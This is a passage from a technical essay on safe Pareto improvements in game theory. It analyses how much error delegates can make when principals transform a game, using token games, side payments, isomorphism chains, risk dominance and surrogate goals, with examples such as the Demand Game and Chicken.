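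Relying on a lower bound has a strategic drawback, since each parliament wants to look as if it will stand firm. A parliament can sign an exact SPI while still insisting that the other side would have backed down. But signing an approximate SPI suggests that the parliament thought war was a real possibility, which the other side could treat as a sign of weakness.

### When the margin has to be zero

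None of this would matter if every outcome had a positive margin. But three of the four relevant outcomes in the Demand Game do not, and no other SPI using the same resources could change that.

A combination of payoffs is feasible if the principals can bring it about by some lottery over the outcomes of the default game. A default outcome a is Pareto-optimal among feasible payoffs if no feasible combination gives one player more without giving another less. In an SPI, the counterpart Φ(a) must be at least as good as a for everyone. If a is Pareto-optimal in this sense, Φ(a) can't be better for anyone, so it must pay every player exactly what a pays, and every player's margin at a is zero.

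*Promises Made, Promises Kept* uses the same step to work out which games have SPIs. In the Demand Game, the two countries' payoffs can add up to at most 2. They already add up to 2 by default whenever there is no war, so only war can be improved on.

Now suppose that the principals take seriously a model under which the delegates would certainly have reached a, and that a mismatch may lead to an outcome b whose payoffs differ from those of Φ(a). Because Φ(a) is Pareto-optimal, some player must get less from b than from Φ(a). That player has no margin to offset the loss and so loses in expectation, however small ε is. So without some knowledge of how likely the other default outcomes are, no positive ε is safe for everyone.

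The exception is a transformed game in which each player's payoff is the same in every outcome, because mismatches then make no difference. Such a game has to give each player at least as much as their best possible default outcome. Sauerberg and Oesterheld count it among the "simple" SPIs, in which every outcome of the new game is at least as good for everyone as every outcome of the old one. In the Demand Game, each country would have to receive 2, but only 2 is available in total. Simple SPIs are uncommon in general. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found one in 7.5% of the random two-player games they generated, 50,000 of each size from three to nine actions per player.

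A zero margin can also rule out a much larger gain. In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, two players could get 3 each from a pair of actions that they would never choose by default. Instead, they play a variant of Chicken in which the winner gets 4 and the loser gets 0. No lottery gives the winner 4 and the loser more than 0, so an SPI has to leave those payoffs unchanged, although the players could have had a total of 6 instead of 4.

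### Token games and side payments

To create a margin where none exists, the principals have to make more payoffs feasible. Much of the recent work on SPIs does this with token games. In a token game, the players make symbolic moves, for instance by writing them on paper and revealing them at the same time. The moves have no consequences of their own, but the players have committed beforehand to respond to each combination of moves with particular actions in the real game. These commitments determine the payoffs for each combination. The players can also commit to a lottery, using a public or cryptographic coin flip that an outsider can check afterwards.

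Lotteries can sometimes give every player a margin in every outcome. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. By default, each claims part of it, either with its navy or by an announcement. A country that sends its navy alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. Two announcements give each side 2, and two navies give each −10. The countries would never claim the whole seaway by default, but they could commit to both claiming it, with a lottery to decide which of them sends its navy. That country gets 8, and the other, which only makes an announcement, gets −1. Their payoffs total 7, while the default outcomes never total more than 5. The paper multiplies every default payoff by 0.6 and adds 2, so a country that would have got 5 gains nothing. Adding 1 to every default payoff would also have been feasible, and would have given both countries a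 margin of 1 in every outcome.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld add side payments, which let the drivers in their version of Chicken halve every payoff and add 2.5. In the full game, "Chicken with Concede", Player 2 can also concede, which gives 8 to Player 1 and 0 to Player 2. Conceding is always worse for Player 2 than swerving, so Player 2 never concedes by default, but the payoffs from conceding total 8, while those of the default outcomes total at most 6.

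The players can share this surplus. If Player 1 makes the token move for daring and Player 2 makes the token move for swerving, Player 2 actually concedes and Player 1 transfers 3 to Player 2, which leaves 5 for Player 1 and 3 for Player 2. If both make the token move for daring, they run a lottery in which they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, which gives each an expected payoff of −2.

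Sauerberg and Oesterheld use the surplus in another way in the proof of one of their theorems. Let d be the highest total payoff available minus the highest total payoff of any possible default outcome. If d is positive, each of the n players can receive d/n more than their default payoff in every outcome. In Chicken with Concede, d is 8 − 6 = 2, so each player can receive 1 more. The table compares the two designs for Player 1.

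| Default outcome | Default payoff | Halve and add 2.5 (margin) | Add 1 (margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 | −2 (7) | −8 (1) |
| Player 1 dares, Player 2 swerves | 5 | 5 (0) | 6 (1) |
| Player 1 swerves, Player 2 dares | 1 | 3 (2) | 2 (1) |
| Both swerve | 3 | 4 (1) | 4 (1) |
| Largest loss from a mismatch | | 7 | 14 |

If the players add 1 to every payoff, neither loses in expectation as long as ε is at most 1/14, or about 7%. This holds however the default game would have gone, so p doesn't matter. If they instead halve the payoffs, Player 1 has no protection against a mismatch when Player 2 would certainly have given way, but a mismatch can also do only half as much damage. If the players would have used the randomising equilibrium, the expected margin with halved payoffs is 7/6 and the largest loss is 7, so ε can be as high as 1/6, or about 17%. Which design is more robust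 therefore depends on what the players know about the default.

The same trick works for Oesterheld and Conitzer's variant of Chicken. The players' combined payoff can reach 6 but is at most 4 in any default outcome, so side payments can add 1 to each player's payoff in every default outcome. Lotteries alone could not improve on the winner's and loser's payoffs.

An example in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* replaces every payoff x in a version of Chicken with 2x + 4, so the margin is x + 4. Players who were already doing well gain the most, whereas they gain the least when payoffs are halved. Doubling the stakes also doubles the losses from mismatches. Applied to the Demand Game with a war cost of 3, this change would turn −3 into −2 and 2 into 8. The smallest margin would be 1 and the largest loss 10, so the tolerable ε would be 10% for any p. At a war cost of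 5, the change would turn −5 into −6 and would no longer be an improvement.

Payments do not always help both players, though. In the random games of Sauerberg and Oesterheld, payments raised the share of games with a token-game SPI from 9% to 46%, but in 71% of the games where payments allowed such an SPI, only one player could gain. The other player then has a margin of zero in every outcome. For example, in a version of Chicken where Player 1 gets 6 for daring alone and Player 2 gets only 5, the best available SPI raises Player 1's payoffs from −9 to −6, from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 3.6, but leaves all of Player 2's payoffs unchanged. Player 2 therefore has no gain to offset a loss from a mismatch, even if a crash is likely.

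Commitments to destroy some of one's own payoff are similarly limited. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that if a two-player game has no SPI using token games alone, such commitments can create one for at most one of the players.

### Selling the benefit to an outsider

In the Demand Game, the countries can't build a margin from their own resources, because they already share the highest possible total whenever there is no war. The extra payoff would have to come from somebody else. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's scheme, it comes from an outside bettor, who pays a fixed sum in advance and collects money if there is a crash. Their example is a game of Chicken whose payoffs are those of the armed Demand Game doubled and raised by 1, so it is easy to translate to the Demand Game.

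Aliceland and Bobbesia commit to settle the dispute with a token game and never to fight. If the game ends in a token war, neither country fights, which is worth 1 to each, and each pays 6 to a bettor. Each ends up with −5, as it would have in a real war, so Alice and Bob have the same incentives as before. A bettor who thinks a token war will happen with probability q should be willing to pay up to 12q in advance. The countries split that sum, so each gains 6q in every outcome.

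If q is 1/36, as in the randomising equilibrium, each country receives 1/6. It has exchanged a gain of 6 in the event of war for this small gain, which it gets whether or not there is war. A parliament certain of victory now has a reason to sign, since it gets 1/6 on top of the 2 it expects.

The drawback is that the token war costs real money. A mismatch could turn a victory worth 2 into a loss of 5, so Lᵢ rises from 2 to 7. With the sale, the countries can tolerate an ε of at most 1/42, or 2.4%, whatever the probability of war, which makes the guarantee more robust to ignorance about p. But it is less robust to mismatches whenever p is above about 0.8%, because in their original transformed game they could tolerate an ε of up to 3p.

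Sauerberg and Oesterheld need three further assumptions to ensure the sale doesn't affect play. The players must make no other commitments before the sale, since they could use them to make bad outcomes more likely and so raise the price. The bettor must have no influence over the game. And the players must not revise their beliefs about each other based on the price, which they can ensure by keeping the proceeds in escrow and the price hidden until the game is over. But a principal who doesn't know the price doesn't know the margin either, and so can't work out how much error it will cover. Principals who delegate could perhaps look at the price and keep it from their delegates.

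If no outsider will bet, two groups of players with separate games could swap their contracts, so that each group receives what the other pays out. The swap is an SPI even if neither group assigns any probabilities. However, each group's gain depends on the outcome of the other group's game and may be zero, so the swap provides no fixed margin against mismatches.

### Choosing an SPI that tolerates errors

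When several SPIs are available, the principals can consider robustness when choosing among them. Oesterheld and Conitzer remark that, when token moves can stand for any feasible payoffs, one can efficiently find the SPI that maximises the minimum improvement across players and outcomes. They don't discuss approximate correspondence, but the improvement in an outcome is the margin, so this SPI also maximises the smallest margin. If the smallest margin is t, every player's expected margin is at least t under any model of the delegates. Nobody then loses in expectation as long as ε is at most t/Lᵢ for every player i.

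For token games with payments, the calculation is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The unknowns are the scale and the added constant for each player's payoffs. The program finds the largest t such that every margin is at least t and no outcome requires a higher total than the game can supply.

This criterion cannot rank SPIs if any possible default outcome is Pareto-optimal among the available payoffs, because the smallest margin is then zero for every SPI. The principals would have to compare expected margins instead, using a lower bound for the probability of conflict.

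The other weakness is that the criterion ignores the size of the losses. Suppose Player 1's payoff from conceding in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's game were 12 instead of 8. Adding 3 to every default payoff would maximise the smallest margin, but a mismatch could still reduce a player's payoff by 14, so the design would tolerate an ε of only 21%. The players could instead agree to take 6 each whatever happened. The smallest margin would be only 1, since the best default payoff is 5, but no mismatch could hurt anyone.

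Maximising the tolerable ε directly would make more sense and is not much harder. In a token game with payments, Lᵢ is the player's scale multiplied by the range of their default payoffs, so for any fixed ε, the requirement that every margin be at least εLᵢ is still linear in the unknowns. One can solve the program for a series of values of ε and keep the highest for which it has a solution.

All these calculations treat ε as given, but it may depend on the design. Token moves, lotteries, side payments and bettors all make the new game less like the old one, which may cause mismatches. An opponent who expects errors may also change its strategy to exploit them. Oesterheld and Conitzer raise a related worry about Chicken, where drivers win their peers' admiration by accepting a grave risk. A driver who wins with a piece of paper may earn less admiration, and if that loss exceeds the margin,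 the new game is worse for that driver even when everyone plays exactly as predicted.

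## Are nearly identical games played nearly identically?

The mismatch probability depends on the delegates and usually also on how closely the transformed game resembles the default game. Principals cannot always make the two exactly isomorphic. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a rival threatens to spend $100 on negative ads about a business unless its owner leaves the local market. A surrogate goal should make the owner's AI agent mind a threat to burn the $100 just as much. An agent that minds 95% as much might seem close enough.

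Suppose the agent gives in whenever leaving the market would cost less than the threat seems worth, which is $100 for the threat of ads and $95 for the threat of burning money. If the cost of leaving is equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $200, the agent's responses to the two threats differ 2.5% of the time. If leaving always costs $98, they always differ. So the 95% figure doesn't determine the mismatch probability.

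The isomorphism assumption doesn't help here, because it covers only exactly isomorphic games. Suppose Alice and Bob dread an unarmed clash 95% as much as war, so that it counts as −4.75 to them instead of −5. The other outcomes still pay 2, 0 and 1, and no rescaling leaves those three numbers alone while turning −4.75 into −5. (If they cared 95% as much about every outcome, that would be a mere rescaling.)

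In the book that Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine, these two games are on different pages, and the recommendations on those pages need not be related. If both pages recommend the randomising equilibrium, each delegate demands with probability 16.7% on one page and 17.4% on the other. The exact assumption holds whether each delegate's recommendations are drawn independently for the two pages or with the same random number. The outcomes fail to correspond 49% of the time with independent draws, but only 1.4% of the time with a shared number.

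### A chain of nearly identical games

We can't also assume that delegates are certain to play nearly isomorphic games in corresponding ways, because that contradicts the assumption about exactly isomorphic games. No published work on SPIs appears to contain the argument for this, but we can work it out using the armed part of the Demand Game.

Suppose Alice and Bob each press one of two buttons. Left demands the desert and Right refrains. After they press, there is a probability t that a fault swaps what the buttons do for both of them. The expected payoffs are then a blend of those in the original game and those in a copy with the buttons swapped. Brandl and Brandt (2023), in *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium*, likewise treat a coin toss between two games as equivalent to their blend.

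| t | Both Left | Alice Left, Bob Right | Alice Right, Bob Left | Both Right | Chance of Left in the randomising equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5, −5 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 1/6 |
| 1/4 | −3.5, −3.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 1.5 | −0.5, −0.5 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | −2, −2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | −2, −2 | 1/2 |
| 3/4 | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | −3.5, −3.5 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | −5, −5 | 5/6 |

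Neither button ever dominates the other. If the other delegate presses Right, pressing Left is better by 1 + 4t. If the other delegate presses Left, pressing Right is better by 5 − 4t.

We can go from t = 0 to t = 1 in 100 steps, with no payoff changing by more than 0.06 in any step. If the delegates are certain to press the same buttons in games this similar, they press the same buttons in the last game as in the first. But the first and last games are isomorphic, and the only isomorphism between them swaps Left and Right for both players. The exact assumption therefore implies that both delegates press different buttons in the last game than in the first, which is a contradiction. A stricter standard of similarity doesn't help, because we could take more and smaller steps.

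The chain also limits how rare mismatches can be. If the exact assumption holds between the first and last games, the delegates must change buttons at some step, so the probability of a mismatch somewhere along the chain is 1. That probability can't exceed the sum of the steps' mismatch probabilities, so the sum is at least 1. With 100 steps, the average mismatch probability is then at least 1% per step. If the delegates fail to follow the isomorphism 10% of the time, the sum must still be at least 0.9.

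We might try to rescue the extension by borrowing the wording of the exact assumption, which requires only that delegates follow *some* isomorphism. The games at t = 0.49 and t = 0.51 are exactly isomorphic if we swap the buttons and nearly isomorphic if we don't. Delegates could switch buttons there without losing much, since the outcomes they would be exchanging have almost the same payoffs.

But we can choose a chain that avoids the middle by changing only Alice's payoffs first, step by step, and then Bob's. Neither button becomes dominated, because dominance depends only on a player's own payoffs. At every step, one player's payoffs are far from symmetric, so the only near-isomorphism keeps the buttons as they are, and we get the contradiction again. If Bob would have won the original game, at least one player loses 2 in a direct switch to the other pure equilibrium, wherever in the chain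 it happens.

The exact assumption itself requires play to change abruptly. Delegates who satisfy it must press different buttons in the games at t = 0.49 and t = 0.51, although no payoff differs by more than 0.12 between the two games.

### Jumps and gradual shifts

Equilibrium theory alone doesn't imply that play must jump somewhere in the chain. *Sunspot Equilibrium in General Quitting Games* (2018) cites Kohlberg and Mertens's theorem that the set of all pairs of a game and one of its equilibria has the same topological shape as the set of games. This set of pairs is like a folded sheet lying over the games, with several layers wherever a game has several equilibria. Delegates who stay on one layer change their play gradually unless they reach a fold, where the layer ends.

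In the button games, all three equilibria persist throughout the chain. Delegates who always play "Alice Left, Bob Right" never jump between equilibria, but they violate the isomorphism assumption, because Alice wins the desert in the first game and Bob wins it in the last. Delegates who satisfy that assumption and always play a pure equilibrium must jump somewhere along the chain.

In the randomising equilibrium, the probability of Left is (1 + 4t)/6, so it rises from 1/6 to 5/6 in steps of less than one percentage point. The frequencies at the two ends of the chain also match under the isomorphism. The contradiction therefore rules out a guarantee about pairs of outcomes, but along this chain it does not rule out a guarantee about frequencies.

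The pairs still fail to match even if each delegate uses one random number for every game. Each delegate then presses different buttons in the first and last games with probability only 2/3, and both do so with probability 4/9. The isomorphism requires both to do so every time, so it fails in 5/9 of cases.

If the delegates are playing an equilibrium, a small change in payoffs gives them at most a small incentive to deviate. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) proves that if two games' payoffs differ by at most some amount, no player can gain more than twice that amount by deviating when an equilibrium of one game is played in the other. The bound is twice the amount because staying may pay that much less and deviating may pay that much more. So if Alice and Bob use an equilibrium of the original game when a clash counts as −4.75,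 a change of 0.25, neither can gain more than 0.5 by deviating.

This doesn't imply that they will stay near that equilibrium. As Areyan Viqueria and colleagues point out, small changes in payoffs can add or remove equilibria. *Equilibrium payoffs in finite games* (2009) includes a game in which a small perturbation eliminates every equilibrium but one.

*A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) notes that an approximate equilibrium need not be near an exact one. If one action's payoff is always 0.001 higher than another's, always choosing the worse action can be part of an approximate equilibrium, but no exact equilibrium includes that action. A continuity result in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) shows that within a fixed game, approximate equilibria get close to exact ones as the permitted gain from deviating shrinks. But how small that gain must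 be depends on the game. Brandl and Brandt note that however small it is, some game has an approximate equilibrium far from all its exact ones.

Their main theorems concern rules for predicting play from a game's payoffs. They consider three requirements: players use an action that dominates all their others at least some of the time, labels and duplicate actions make no difference, and strategies that players use in two games remain possible in any game whose payoffs are a weighted average of the two. The only rule that meets all three and makes a prediction for every game is the one that allows every Nash equilibrium. A rule that selects only some of the equilibria must therefore violate at least one requirement.

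The second theorem is that a rule that meets the requirements only approximately allows only approximate equilibria. This comes closest to what a principal would want, but it doesn't determine which equilibrium the delegates choose. The proof also requires exact indifference to the names of actions, and Brandl and Brandt leave open whether approximate indifference would be enough.

### A small error that reverses the winner

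Harsanyi and Selten's criterion of risk dominance shows how suddenly the choice of equilibrium can change. To compare two pure equilibria of a two-by-two game, we calculate what each player would lose by deviating alone from each equilibrium, and multiply the two players' losses. The equilibrium with the larger product risk-dominates the other. Rescaling a player's payoffs changes both products by the same factor, so delegates who always play the risk-dominant equilibrium treat isomorphic games alike, as long as there is no tie.

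Suppose war would give Aliceland −5 and Bobbesia −5.1. In the equilibrium where Alice wins the desert, she would lose 1 by refraining and Bob would lose 5.1 by demanding, so the product of their losses is 5.1. In the equilibrium where Bob wins, Alice would lose 5 by demanding and Bob would lose 1 by refraining, so the product is 5. The delegates choose the equilibrium where Alice wins because its product is larger.

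The parliaments now tell their delegates to treat an unarmed clash exactly like war, but Bob dreads it only 95% as much. The first product falls to about 4.85, and the delegates switch to the equilibrium where Bob wins. Aliceland gets 0 instead of 2 because of a 5% error in one of Bob's payoffs. If Alice also dreaded the clash only 95% as much as war, the products would be about 4.85 and 4.75, and she would still win. The outcome here depends on the difference between the two delegates' errors. In the original Demand Game, where war gives both countries −5, the products are equal, so the slightest difference would decide the winner.

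A sudden switch matters less when one person is deciding alone. If they change from one action to another just as the second becomes better, they lose almost nothing. But Aliceland loses the whole desert because the switch happens where the two products are equal, and its own payoffs from the two equilibria are still far apart there.

The theory of global games gives some reason to take risk dominance seriously. In these models, each player observes the payoffs with a small private error. Carlsson and van Damme showed in 1993 that in two-by-two games, repeated elimination of dominated strategies leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors shrink, if the players consider a wide enough range of possible payoffs. So small errors of observation can single out one equilibrium, and they don't necessarily make the choice of equilibrium less sensitive to the payoffs.

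One assumption in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* compares games that are similar but not isomorphic. In the first game, two players each choose a risky or a safe action. They get 8 each if both take the risk and 7 each if both play safe. If only one takes the risk, that player gets 0 and the other gets 4. The second game makes taking the risk more attractive to both players. Player 1 gets 1 more for taking the risk, whatever Player 2 does. Player 2 gets 1 instead of 0 for taking the risk alone, and 3 instead of 4 for playing safe while Player 1 takes the risk.

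The assumption is that players may jump from playing safe in the first game to taking the risk in the second, but not the reverse. This isn't enough for an SPI, since two players who would have played safe, for 7 each, might now fail to coordinate and get 1 and 3. If we also assume that they reach a pure equilibrium in the second game, they both play safe or both take the risk, and neither is worse off than in the first game. The paper includes such an equilibrium assumption but describes it as questionable when a game has several equilibria.

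### How errors add up

The last argument relied on two correspondences. If each fails with probability at most 2%, the conclusion fails with probability at most 4%, because it can fail only if at least one of them does. The same reasoning applies when we chain a correspondence between a first and second game with one between the second and a third. It also applies when we intersect two correspondences between the same games, keeping only the outcomes both allow, which makes the prediction more precise but less certain.

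If two exact correspondences leave an outcome of the first game with no possible counterpart, the delegates never reach that outcome. If the correspondences can fail with probabilities ε₁ and ε₂, the delegates may reach it with probability up to ε₁ + ε₂. In the button games, the chain of small steps and the isomorphism leave every outcome of the first game without a counterpart, so the failure probabilities must sum to at least 1.

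Errors can accumulate in the same way in Brandl and Brandt's work. Their approximate requirement about blends covers any number of games at once. If it covered only pairs, a blend of k games would take k − 1 applications, and the permitted error δ would grow to (k − 1)δ. Also, after the first blend, the players may use only something close to the original strategies, so the next application may have no exact match to start from.

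For the Demand Game, we can eliminate the four unarmed actions one at a time and then apply the isomorphism. If each of these five steps has a 1% chance of failing, the probability of a mismatch between the first and last games is at most 5%. It may be much lower, since failures may coincide or cancel out. If the principals can test the delegates on the first and last games directly, they don't need to add up the failure probabilities of the steps.

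Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that one can rearrange any derivation from their two assumptions to use the isomorphism assumption only once, because two exact isomorphisms in a row amount to a single exact isomorphism. Near-isomorphisms don't combine this way, and a hundred of them in a row can lead to a matching that isn't close to an isomorphism, as in the button games.

### Inference from exact correspondences

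Principals may have many games to choose from and many assumptions about how the games relate. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* studies what the principals can infer if all the assumptions are certain. It treats each game as a variable whose value is the outcome the delegates would reach, and each correspondence as a constraint on two variables. One game is a safe improvement on another if its outcome is at least as good in every combination of outcomes that satisfies all the constraints.

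Deciding whether this holds is co-NP-complete in general. If the answer is no, a single combination of outcomes proves it and is easy to check, but nobody knows a fast method that always confirms a yes. The problem remains co-NP-complete even if we include the two standard assumptions, limit the size of the games, and compare outcomes by whether they are better for everyone.

The obvious method, repeatedly applying simple rules such as chaining, intersecting and reversing correspondences, misses some valid conclusions in general. Suppose four variables have the same three possible values, and every two of them must differ. This is impossible because there are only three values. But each rule involves at most three variables at a time, and any three can differ. The paper shows that no set of rules can be complete if each rule uses only a bounded number of correspondences.

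The rules do yield every valid conclusion if the constraints are max-closed. Constraints are max-closed if the outcomes of each game can be ranked so that whenever a constraint allows two pairs of outcomes, it also allows the pair with the higher-ranked outcome from each game. The standard assumptions meet this condition, as do the assumptions about risky actions and pure equilibria, so principals who rely on these assumptions can find safe improvements in polynomial time. The result extends to infinitely many games because any valid conclusion follows from finitely many of them.

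These results don't carry over directly to approximate correspondences. If we treated it as certain that nearly isomorphic games are played nearly identically, no combination of outcomes in the button games would satisfy all the constraints. Every game would then count as a safe improvement on every other, because no allowed combination would have a worse outcome. The paper avoids this by considering only constraints that can all hold together.

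If we instead give each constraint a probability of failure, a derivation still bounds the probability that its conclusion is false. The conclusion can be false only if one of the assumptions behind it fails, so the bound is the sum of their failure probabilities, counting each assumption once even if the derivation uses it several times. If the assumptions are certain, their number doesn't matter, but if each can fail 1% of the time, the bound reaches 100% with 100 assumptions and is useless. Principals would therefore need the derivation with the lowest total, whereas the paper's algorithm only determines whether a derivation exists.

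Even the lowest total would sometimes miss some of what the probabilities imply. In the example with four variables, at least one of the six constraints must fail every time, so the failure probabilities must sum to at least 1, but this can't be derived from the simple rules.

### Delegates who sometimes play dominated actions

Real players violate the assumption about dominated actions as well as the isomorphism assumption. Economists often model such mistakes with quantal response equilibrium, in which players are more likely to choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones. According to *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025), this model has explained departures from Nash equilibrium in a wide range of experiments.

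In its common logit version, the odds of choosing a worse action over a better one fall exponentially with the difference in expected payoffs, so eliminating the worse action is safer when the difference is large. Against an armed opponent in the Demand Game, going unarmed is worse than an armed refrain by at least 5. If the model's precision parameter is 1, each unarmed action is less than 1% as likely as the armed refrain. In "Chicken with Concede", Sauerberg and Oesterheld's game in which Player 2 has an extra action, conceding can be worse than swerving by as little as 1. At the same precision, Player 2 might concede up to 37% as often as they swerve.

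Such mistakes can turn an SPI into a loss for the other side. If Alice mistakenly leaves her army at home while Bob is armed, Bobbesia gets 5 by default but at most 2, and possibly 0, in the transformed game. It can therefore lose up to 5, whereas a country loses at most 2 from other mismatches in the Demand Game. Suppose that by default war has probability p and Alice makes this mistake with probability m. If nothing else goes wrong, Bobbesia's expected change is at least 6p − 5m, so it doesn't lose on average if m is at most 1.2p.

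Assuming more about the delegates' rationality makes more SPIs available. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also try eliminating actions that are worse than some random mixture of other actions, even if no single action dominates them. This raises the share of random games with an SPI by 11% to 53% in relative terms, depending on the type of SPI. But these additional SPIs rely on delegates never making the subtler mistake of playing such an action.

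Logit delegates can also violate the isomorphism assumption. If we halve all their payoffs, the new game is isomorphic to the old one, but they choose as if their precision had halved. This affects the version of Chicken in which the players halve every payoff and add 2.5, because delegates make more mistakes when the differences between payoffs are smaller. The SPI in the Demand Game avoids this problem because it leaves the scale of the payoffs unchanged.

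## When does noise only shrink the benefit, and when does it leave someone worse off?

Two errors with the same probability can do very different amounts of harm. If Alice gives way in 5% of disputes that she would have won, Aliceland loses the desert in those disputes. If she instead brings an army to 5% of disputes after both parliaments have agreed to disarm, she can invade Bobbesia. We can compare such errors by holding the other side's strategy fixed and calculating how each one changes the principals' payoffs.

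### Errors within the new game

As long as Alice and Bob both leave their armies at home, no mistake they make can bring back war. The outcome of the transformed game can fail to correspond to the default outcome in twelve ways. In three of them, the default outcome would have been war, and each country still gains at least 5 instead of the predicted 6. In another, an unarmed clash replaces mutual restraint, but each country's payoff is the same under both. In the other eight, one country gains 1 or 2 units of payoff and the other loses the same amount.

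The countries' combined payoff therefore never falls, however often the delegates make mistakes. Someone who cared only about the total, or only about preventing war, could accept a mismatch probability of 100%, but a parliament can't, because its own country may end up worse off.

Errors within the transformed game can't leave a player worse off if their worst true payoff there is at least as high as their default payoff. In the Demand Game, this condition holds for both countries if the default outcome would have been war. If one country would have taken the desert, the condition holds only for the other, which would have got nothing.

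Other SPIs don't rule out the worst outcome so completely. In the version of Chicken where Sauerberg and Oesterheld halve every payoff and add 2.5, two token moves for daring lead to a real crash with probability 5/12. Two drivers who would have swerved by default, for 3 each, might both make the token move for daring by mistake and get an expected payoff of −2 each. If both drivers made that move more than 2.4 times as often as they would have crashed by default, the SPI would make crashes more common.

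If a safe Pareto improvement makes everyone strictly better off in every outcome, it can tolerate some errors before anyone loses on average. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example with two robots, where one owner forbids stealing, each owner gains at least 1 compared with the default if the robots choose projects as predicted, and loses at most 2 if they don't. If the prediction fails with probability ε, each owner's expected change is at least (1 − ε) − 2ε. Neither owner therefore loses on average as long as ε is at most 1/3, whichever project the robots would have chosen.

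### When the delegates disagree about which game they are playing

An armed country that meets an unarmed one gets 5, and the unarmed country gets −5. So if Bob believes that both sides have disarmed but Alice doesn't, Bobbesia may suffer as much as it would have in a war.

If Bob would have won the desert, his country gets −5 instead of 2, a loss of 7. With war probability p, each country's expected change is now at least 6p − 7ε, so the largest tolerable ε falls from 3p to 6p/7. If p is 10%, the limit drops from 30% to about 8.6%.

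This limit is too strict if most errors are ordinary ones within the unarmed game. Let ε₁ be the probability of such an error and ε₂ the probability that the delegates disagree about which game is on. Each country's expected change is then at least

6p − 2ε₁ − 7ε₂.

When the probability of war is 10%, the benefit is worth 0.6. If the delegates disagree 2% of the time, this reduces the benefit by at most 0.14, which leaves enough to offset ordinary errors up to 23% of the time.

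When the war payoff is raised to −3, disagreement can be worse than war, because an unarmed country that faces an army still gets −5. Even if the countries would have gone to war by default, the invaded one ends up 2 worse off. The expected margin in this version is only 4p, and the tolerable ε is 4p/7.

Noise can also cause war if both delegates wrongly conclude that the instructions differ. Each then follows the fallback in Oesterheld and Conitzer's conditional instructions, which is to arm and demand, so they go to war even if they would have avoided it by default.

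With a milder fallback, such as playing the default game, the countries would lose only the benefit of the SPI if this double mistake happened. A single mistake would still leave an unarmed country facing an armed one. But a milder fallback is also a weaker deterrent. Bobbesia could instruct Bob to make an armed demand whatever happens, and Alice, who can read that instruction, would do best to give way.

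Errors that affect both sides equally do less damage on average than the worst case suggests. Suppose each delegate independently misreads the other's instructions 1% of the time, and both sides would otherwise have done equally well. Each country then invades about as often as it is invaded, and its expected payoff falls by only about 0.02. This is much less than the 0.17 that the SPI is worth to each country in the randomising equilibrium. But for a country that couldn't survive an invasion, the chance to invade the other would do little to make up for the risk of being invaded.

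The countries can reduce their exposure by keeping their armies. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's SPIs, Alice and Bob first choose between token versions of demanding and refraining. If both choose the demand token, both sides refrain with their armies ready. Otherwise, they carry out the armed actions that their tokens stand for. A country that refrains with its army ready gets at least 0, even if the other side ignores the tokens. A country that obeys the tokens risks war only when it gets the desert because it chose the demand token and the other side didn't. The largest possible loss is still 7, but a disarmed country risks invasion in every dispute.

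Verification helps only if it comes early enough. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* builds SPIs from commitments that others can verify after the fact. Such verification may deter a country from cheating on purpose, but it can't undo an invasion caused by a misunderstanding.

In the example with the robots, a misunderstanding can hurt both owners, whereas an invasion in the Demand Game at least benefits the invader. If Robot 2 doesn't register the ban on stealing and keeps guarding the resource, neither robot gets anything done and both owners get 0. An owner who would have got 4 loses all of it, while each owner still gains at least 1 when nothing goes wrong, so the largest tolerable ε falls from 1/3 to 1/5.

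### Giving in too often or too rarely

With a surrogate goal, only the target of the threats changes anything, and both sides' payoffs depend on how often it gives in. No published work on surrogate goals appears to calculate how much error each side can tolerate, but a simple model is enough to calculate this.

Take the business owner whose rival threatens to run negative ads unless the owner leaves the local market. The surrogate threat is to burn money instead. Let q be the probability that the owner's AI agent gives in to the threat of ads, and q′ the probability that it gives in to the threat of burning money. If the agent gives in, the owner loses d and the rival gains d. Running the ads would harm the owner by h and cost the rival c. Burning money would also cost the rival c but wouldn't harm the owner.

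| | Owner's expected payoff | Rival's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Default threat | −qd − (1 − q)h | qd − (1 − q)c |
| Surrogate threat | −q′d | q′d − (1 − q′)c |

The owner's gain from facing the surrogate threat is (1 − q)h − (q′ − q)d. The first term is the harm from ads that no longer run, and the second is the cost of giving in more often. The owner is therefore no worse off as long as

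q′ − q ≤ (1 − q)h/d.

If the ads would do at least as much harm as leaving the market, h/d is at least 1 and the condition holds for every q′. Even an agent that always gave in to the surrogate threat would then leave the owner no worse off than before. Giving in too often can hurt the owner only if the ads would do less harm than leaving the market.

The rival's expected payoff changes by (q′ − q)(d + c). With equal execution costs, the rival is therefore worse off whenever q′ is below q, however small the difference, because it gets what it demanded less often and bears the cost of carrying out its threat more often.

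A cheaper surrogate threat can make up for this. If burning the money costs the rival only c′, the rival's expected payoff from the surrogate threat is q′d − (1 − q′)c′. This is at least as high as its payoff from the default threat if

q − q′ ≤ (1 − q)(c − c′)/(d + c′).

Suppose the market is worth 100 to each side, the ads cost the rival 100, and the agent gives in to the threat of ads 60% of the time. The rival's expected payoff from that threat is then 20. The owner's is −180 if the ads would do 300 in harm, or −68 if they would do 20. The table shows how these payoffs change under the surrogate threat.

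| Probability of giving in to the surrogate threat | Owner's expected payoff | Rival's, if burning costs 100 | Rival's, if burning costs 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −50 | 0 | 10 |
| 55.6% | −55.6 | 11.1 | 20 |
| 60% | −60 | 20 | 28 |
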